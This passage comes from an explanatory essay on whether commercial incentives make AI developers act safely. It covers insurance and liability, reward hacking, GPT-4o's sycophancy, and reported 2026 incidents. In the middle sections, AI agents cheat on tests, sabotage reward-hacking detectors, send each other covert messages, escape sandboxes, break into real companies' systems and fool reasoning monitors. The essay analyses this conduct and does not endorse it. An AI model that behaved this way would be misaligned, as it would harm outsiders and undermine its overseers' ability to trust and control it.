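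Tsoy finds that the competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win business from its rivals, and much of its gain is their loss. Suppose five agencies sell moderately similar holidays, and doubling the safety data halves the accident rate. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the agencies will aim for about 50% more safety data than would maximise their combined profit.

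The provider may still invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full benefit of its safety work. Together, the agencies would pay more for a safer model, but each negotiates separately and none wants to pay for a benefit its rivals will share. Under one reasonable set of assumptions, a provider that captures half the value of its work may collect only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry.

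This supports Zuckerberg's claim that competition can reward safety, at least among firms that use AI and pay for its mistakes. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes a similar point about products in general. Customers who know that a product endangers them will pay less for it, so the firm can charge more by making it safer. In that case, requiring the firm to buy liability insurance tends to do more harm than good.

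But Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers errors that are common enough for developers to reduce predictably by adding training data, such as toxic language and unqualified advice. It also has only one provider, so it can't show whether competition between AI developers makes them more careful.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more worried about that kind of competition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it can penalise a developer for delaying a model to test it. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but they found little evidence about how well these measures work in the long run.

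Competition for users also does little to protect people who don't use the product. The report gives the example of an AI user making sexual images of someone without their consent. The person depicted isn't the customer, so they can't put pressure on the company by refusing to buy.

### Whether liability and insurance could repair the incentive

Courts could make developers pay for harm to outsiders, but victims would first have to show who was responsible. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing liability law suits AI. Harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves, and several companies may have contributed to the product. If victims had only a one-in-four chance of winning, the firm's expected cost in the $10 trillion example would fall from $2 billion to $500 million. Higher damages would not raise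 that cost, because the firm would already lose everything it owned if it lost the case.

Compulsory insurance looks more promising because the firm has to pay before anything goes wrong. A fair premium for full cover against a 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss would be $100 billion. The firm would not pay that to earn $10 billion, so it would not release the system. The premium would also be due this year, so a manager could not leave the cost to a successor.

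The firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, since 98% of the premium would cover damage it could never be made to pay for. Shavell shows that a firm will buy no insurance if it cares only about its average result and can't pay for all the harm it might do. A more cautious firm may also buy none if its assets are small enough.

A legal requirement to insure works well only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm of $10,000. If the insurer can see their precautions, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500 in premiums, whereas without insurance it would save them only $100.

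If an insurer can't see a firm's precautions, insurance can make the firm more careless, which economists call moral hazard. Shavell describes an electricity company with $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The company might skip inspections and staff training that don't affect its premium, even though it would have paid for them if its own $200 million had been at risk. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason. Insurers of advanced AI would find precautions particularly hard to check, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

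The insurer's wealth is another limit. No insurer could pay $10 trillion, so the premium would reflect only what it could pay. Suppose it could cover at most $500 billion. The firm would pay a $5 billion premium and expect to lose about $2 billion of its own assets, so it would still release the system for the $10 billion gain. The firm's assets and insurance would have to total about $1 trillion to cancel that gain.

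*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a way to make insurers more effective at improving safety. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. Insurers can inspect firms, charge safer ones less, refuse to cover reckless ones and pay for safety research. But in other industries they have set prices too low to win customers and have encouraged clients to hide information. Trout argues that insurance has the most potential to improve safety where one accident could do catastrophic harm to outsiders. Customers already put some pressure on makers over ordinary product faults.

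Trout therefore wants a law that requires the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine risks. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer, giving each a reason to watch the others, much as American reactor owners do. Five developers worth $200 billion each could together put $1 trillion at risk, just enough to cancel the gain in the example, but one disaster would then bankrupt all five. Trout does not expect developers to set up such a scheme unless the law requires it.

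A profit-seeking insurer would charge nothing to cover the risk of extinction, however likely it was, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurance might still help indirectly, if the precautions that prevent a $1 trillion disaster also make extinction less likely.

Governments could let a firm build dangerous systems only if it owned enough to pay for a disaster. Shavell objects that this would shut out firms that could easily afford the expected harm. His example is a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars in damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. In AI, a high enough asset requirement would also protect the richest developers from competition.

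Regulators could also require safety measures before release, which works even when a firm can't pay damages. But they would have to know which measures to require, and a firm that complied could still leave the remaining risk out of its costs. Criminal penalties could deter managers whose company had nothing left to lose. But courts impose prison sentences, like damages, only after the harm, so the threat of prison would not help deter a disaster that left no courts.

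## AI systems that behaved in ways their makers did not want, 2016 to 2026

The AI agents in Pinter's model divert effort from useful work to raising their own scores. Real AI systems have done this for at least a decade, and some have done harm their makers clearly did not want. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. In 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests.

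OpenAI withdrew the flattering version within days because users could see the fault and the company had an earlier version ready. Commercial interest did less to prevent the break-ins. They happened in tests that no customer saw, they harmed outsiders, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of them.

### The boat that would not race

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The program learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward. The reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it circled indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and kept catching fire, but it scored 20% more on average than human players, according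 to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing the intended task. Nobody wanted the boat to go round in circles, and anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote OpenAI's account and later helped found Anthropic, suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the problem.

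### How users' approval made ChatGPT a flatterer

Human feedback became a standard part of training chatbots, and in 2025 it contributed to a fault in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

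OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train its chatbots. The score for each answer combines several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had probably weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

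A developer can make a flattering answer outscore a frank one by changing a single weight, perhaps for good reasons, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality, and 60% of users would give it a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.7 for quality, but 90% would approve. If approval counts for a fifth as much as quality, the frank answer wins by 0.92 to 0.88. If approval counts for half as much, the flattering answer wins by 1.15 to 1.10.

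The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery before launch, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines discourage flattery. The company launched the update because users liked it, despite the testers' unease, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

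The trial with users was a poor safeguard because OpenAI was relying on users' immediate reactions both to train the model and to test it. The trial was therefore likely to miss a fault that came from pleasing people too much. Epic's sepsis tool had passed its early test for a similar reason.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, four days after the release started. Facebook had taken far longer to deal with angry reactions. OpenAI also added tests for flattery and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when trials with users went well.

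This supports Zuckerberg's claim that users won't put up with an AI that serves them badly, at least when the fault is obvious. But users' preferences had also helped create the fault. A slightly less flattering model might have pleased people without embarrassing anyone, leaving OpenAI little commercial reason to withdraw it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed the older model's warmth that the company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

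OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy, but it takes longer to measure, and people can be satisfied for a long time with advice that is bad for them.

### When cheating in training spreads

GPT-4o's training had more or less directly rewarded the unwanted behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether rewarding one kind of bad behaviour also produces others that nobody rewarded, which would be more worrying.

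Researchers took a language model that had not yet had safety training and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early in a way that counted as a pass. They then trained the model on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models and knew were vulnerable to cheating.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing programming tests, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer.

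Ordinary safety training fixed only part of this. After training on typical chatbot conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only by chatting with it would have thought the problem had gone. Three other remedies worked better:

- The researchers could stop the model from cheating in the first place.
- They could give it more varied safety training, including situations closer to an agent's work.
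- They could tell it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

The last remedy cut the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated on nearly every task. This is probably because the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct. When cheating is allowed, it no longer suggests bad character, much as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar.

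The experiment shows that cheating can spread in this way, but not how often it does in normal training, because the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later experiment with a wider range of tasks. The company trained a large model on 80 real training environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring) that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found vulnerable.

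The resulting model would do a great deal of harm for a high score. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons when the program grading its answers would reward it for doing so. Another language model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing real was at risk. Neither the same model before this training nor several Claude models that Anthropic had released misbehaved as much, which makes it fairly clear that the 80 environments caused the difference.

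Anthropic had a commercial reason to remove training environments that rewarded cheating, because customers who want working software don't want an AI that fakes test results. It had been trying to remove them for some time. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. By the spring it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It stopped changing them for about a month in April, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults that included cheating and broken tasks.

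Even then, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, and flawed environments stayed in training. Anthropic suspects that these flaws contributed to its break-ins that year but does not think they were the only cause.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

By mid-2026, cheating was common in tests of how well AI systems could hack computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked for cheating by five leading models in such tests. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

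In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from closed-off computing environments where the company was testing several models on hacking exercises. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also entered systems belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company had never planned to release was responsible for most of this.

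No human directed the agents to do this. They did it mainly to cheat, by looking for answers to the exercises. OpenAI used the boat race from ten years earlier to illustrate its explanation. Of the 898 exercises, there were 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some of these may have had no solution. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked.

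Most of the agents had already found the answers they needed. They kept going because they had read that they would also be marked on using the proper method. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so the break-in didn't improve their marks.

The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to leave one another messages, which made the misbehaviour spread. One agent paused when it recognised that attacking a real company was unauthorised, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

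OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. One of its teams noticed the unauthorised messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an internal system failed in early July, security staff repaired it and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that failure did not know how significant the messages were. As at Boeing, decision-makers lacked information that people elsewhere in the company had.

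Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after it had contacted Hugging Face about login details found in OpenAI's investigation.

OpenAI protected the products it sold much better than its internal tests. When it later ran the hacking exercises with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. It found that the monitors' current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

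Developers have a partial excuse, since they reduce safeguards in hacking tests to find out what a model can do. But a monitor that alerts a human would not have spoiled the test. Commercial interest gives a company a strong reason to protect its customers but a weaker one to protect strangers from its experiments. This is why Pinter cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of an externality.

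### Claude's break-ins during tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own records of hacking tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January, and then searched roughly 481 million records without finding any others as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In each case, Claude was trying to retrieve a secret from a fictional target.

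| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
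| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing everything as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided at first that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised it was not |

Human error clearly contributed, and in July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September, after a longer investigation, it changed its mind and concluded that the models had been reckless and had shown "biased reasoning" by interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue.

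The best evidence for this came from replaying the Mythos 5 incident with small changes. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

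This resembles the self-deception that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to AI developers, although nobody knows whether a language model believes anything the way a person does. Anthropic warned against inferring too much about what Claude believed from what it wrote.

The internal research model's decision to stop may also have been luck, since it continued the attack in most replays. The models were trying too hard to do what they had been told, but Anthropic found no sign that any of them had tried to hide what they were doing, worked together or pursued a goal of their own.

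Anthropic had not detected misalignment this severe in its checks before release. Its staff had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. After the incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model raised the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

In 9 of 43 runs of an AISI test, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error can't explain what happened.

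These incidents are a problem for the argument from staged adoption, which relies on systems failing while the stakes are low. The agents did fail early, before any customer had given them important work. But a test is only low-stakes if the tester can contain the system, and more capable systems are harder to contain. The defender's best reply is that the damage was limited and both companies learned from it. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic introduced monitors that can block an action.

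### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic's later models behave better in its tests. When its researchers recreated the situation behind the Mythos 5 break-in, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic considers the 30% rate concerning but is unsure how much a simulation reveals about real behaviour.

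The improvement was larger in Siren, a test described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). The test gives a model routine work in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something useful outside. Mythos 5 used off-limits credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Such figures are harder to interpret because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this awareness influenced a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

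Recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but they are much less likely than earlier models to then misuse what they find. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures, such as telling the model the rules and giving it a way to report weaknesses, cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%.

Commercial interest probably helped here. Companies that let an agent work on their computers badly want it to stay within its permissions, as does the public. The incidents had also embarrassed Anthropic publicly, but it had begun removing flawed training environments months before it knew about the incidents, so the embarrassment can't account for all of the improvement.

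Developers may find later faults harder to notice. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests suggesting that several features that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitoring an agent by having another AI read its reasoning can fail even when the reasoning is visible. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

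### Driverless cars, where harm is easy to trace

Driverless cars are also AI systems that learn from data and sometimes do things their makers don't want. But when one hits somebody, witnesses can see which company it belongs to, and the car's cameras have usually recorded the collision.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

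California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The department said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The company had not properly told officials about the dragging. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

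General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Danger was therefore only part of the reason, but the accident had set Cruise back by more than a year while its main rival, Waymo, kept growing.

The case partly supports the no-incentive argument, because a single serious injury did enormous damage to the company responsible. But California took the cars off the road before Cruise did, and Cruise at first said too little about the accident. Atomic Energy of Canada had likewise played down the first Therac-25 injuries.

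Waymo has a much better record. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo has an obvious interest in this figure, but car crashes leave records that other people can check.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, going further than California had required, but continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a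 fault it could not yet fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

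## What AI developers did when they believed their systems might be dangerous, 2015 to 2026

Before they had built much AI, the founders of several leading AI companies said publicly that it might kill everyone, and they went ahead. This counts against LeCun's expectation that developers won't build human-level AI if they can't make it safe. Waymo did show that kind of restraint when it took its cars off freeways nationwide after several of them had problems in California.

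AI developers have since shown some restraint by delaying training, letting outsiders evaluate their systems and withholding dangerous findings. But none of the leading companies has stopped developing AI, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind.

### What the founders said

Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If Anyone Builds It quotes similar remarks by other founders. Elon Musk, who helped start OpenAI, called AI "far more dangerous than nukes". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

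*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei was discussing the risk from AI in 2013, before he worked in technology. By 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI and worried that companies would neglect safety in an arms race. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. This is one man's recollection, but it shows that people inside OpenAI were debating the problem of rivals within two years of its founding.

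The founders gave different reasons for building AI anyway. Amodei, a former biologist, thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. He also came to believe that the size of the risk depended on how people built the technology. Musk later decided that AI was coming with or without him. Engineers now often say that China would otherwise build it first, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *If Anyone Builds It* that people didn't say this when OpenAI began. Competition with China is therefore a poor explanation of why the founders started, though it may still be a good reason to continue.

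Thomas Midgley, by contrast, insisted that leaded petrol was safe for the public. None of the makers in the historical cases announced at the outset that their product might cause a disaster on this scale.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, founded by Amodei and other former OpenAI employees, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy dealt with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training" if it became able to build more powerful models before it had the right safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

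This was close to LeCun's prediction, written down in advance by a company that would have to carry it out. Anthropic then revised the policy several times, as its version history records:

| Version | Date | Main changes that affected pausing or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards fall behind. |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | It keeps the promise. Signs that a model could copy itself and survive unaided now lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. |
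| 2.2 | May 2025 | It keeps the promise, but its current level of security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | It drops the promise and commits to delay only in certain situations. |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | It makes clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. |

Some of the earlier changes had reasonable explanations. Anthropic argued, for example, that few employees could steal a model, so employees added little to the risk. The February 2026 rewrite was much more important. Anthropic explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Fortune (2026) reported that Jared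 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. Both involve highly capable models, roughly those that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk of catastrophe, it will also delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

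Neither commitment covers a close race against a rival that is careless or whose safety measures are unknown. Yet a company is most tempted to cut corners in such a race. It may also be the most likely situation, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic made the change as its models were getting harder to assess. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, an ability that would have triggered extra requirements. But it admitted that ruling this out confidently was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. We cannot know whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise, because it changed the policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking that promise.

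According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly and added other duties, including a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A conditional promise that a company will keep may also be worth more than an unconditional one that it won't. But the change shows that even the company best known for its caution would not commit to stopping alone.

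### The dispute over slowing down

In June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic called for a way to let leading developers and governments slow or pause AI development together, according to Quartz (2026). They worried that AI might soon design its own successors without human help. OpenAI agreed that no single company should decide the pace and said that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

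After the break-ins that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. OpenAI committed to a two-week halt in reinforcement learning. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with some hacking tests, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The engineers could return to their old jobs only when their new teams had met security targets. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

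The dispute became much more public a week later, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, supported him in a post on X: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that he expected humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone built it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

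*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 12 September with a plan to slow down. It gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By 2026 he thought another year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But he did not propose to halt training, and the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to admit outside evaluators. Limiting the speed of progress would require other companies and governments to take part.

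Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceX all endorsed a potential pause that weekend, and stock markets dipped the following Monday, as Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. Mark Zuckerberg argued that the market already gave companies enough reason to be careful. President Trump refused to slow AI down and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

The companies had a great deal of money at stake. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry would spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Companies would have to earn that money back, which gave them a strong reason to stay ahead of their competitors. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it listed on 19 November, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the day (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).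 Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh other aims against profit, but its new shareholders paid a price based on expectations of rapid growth.

Five days later, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Its sources were more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

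Unnamed sources can't establish how common these views are, and worried people have more reason than others to call a journalist. But neither company dismissed the problem in its reply. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic's point about internal models is a problem for LeCun's argument. He expects customers to reject a dangerous machine, but customers can't reject a model that its developer never releases. The developer can still profit from the model by using it for research, and the model can still harm outsiders, as OpenAI's research model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

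### What the companies gave up

The largest known sacrifice an AI developer has made for safety is probably Anthropic's decision to delay its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) revealed on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, he explained in remarks quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said no incident had forced the decision. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay used up at least half its lead.

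A commenter under that post asked whether the company might have finished training one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders can't yet tell whether the pause was real. Anthropic also adopted a smaller measure. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

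Outside evaluators could help to check such claims. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, the kind of access Anthropic's own staff have. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI made a similar arrangement with four organisations, including METR, in November, though it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

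These arrangements go further than anything de Havilland, AECL or Boeing did voluntarily before their accidents. They make it harder for a company to overlook a danger or keep it quiet. But critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Olson reports that many safety organisations employ former staff of the companies they study and accept free use of those companies' models, and that sceptics object to METR's financial and personal ties with Anthropic.

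The companies have also withheld knowledge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

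Withholding the methods was clearly responsible, but it was also in the companies' interest. Both depend on encryption themselves and brought forward their own move to newer standards. If criminals had used a published method to rob banks, everyone would have known whom to blame. The companies could also take credit for the discovery without revealing how to use it. The no-incentive argument predicts this kind of restraint, because the harm would have been sudden, traceable and bad for the maker.

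### Why they kept building

Companies most often justify building the technology by saying that a rival would build it anyway. Their conduct is broadly consistent with this. A company that wanted to slow down but feared falling behind would refuse to stop alone and would support limits that applied to everyone, and Anthropic has done both. DuPont behaved similarly over CFCs, supporting a treaty once it would bind European producers too.

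Amodei has a more ambitious reason, which is to lead the "race to the top". He thinks this works partly through recruitment. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Competition could plausibly reward safety this way, but Amodei is not a neutral witness and the essay gives no figures.

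A commenter on LessWrong used rough numbers to illustrate the case for staying in the race. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster if a careful company builds the most advanced AI, and a 40% chance if somebody else does. If somebody else is certain to build it, the careful company doubles the risk by dropping out. But if dropping out would leave only a 40% chance that anyone builds it, the risk falls to 16%, so the company should drop out.

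The answer therefore depends partly on whether the careful company makes its rivals go faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks it does. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Anthropic encourages others both to adopt its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence, and that the practices are still "woefully inadequate". Every company that considers itself the careful one can also argue that it should take part, and they can't all be right.

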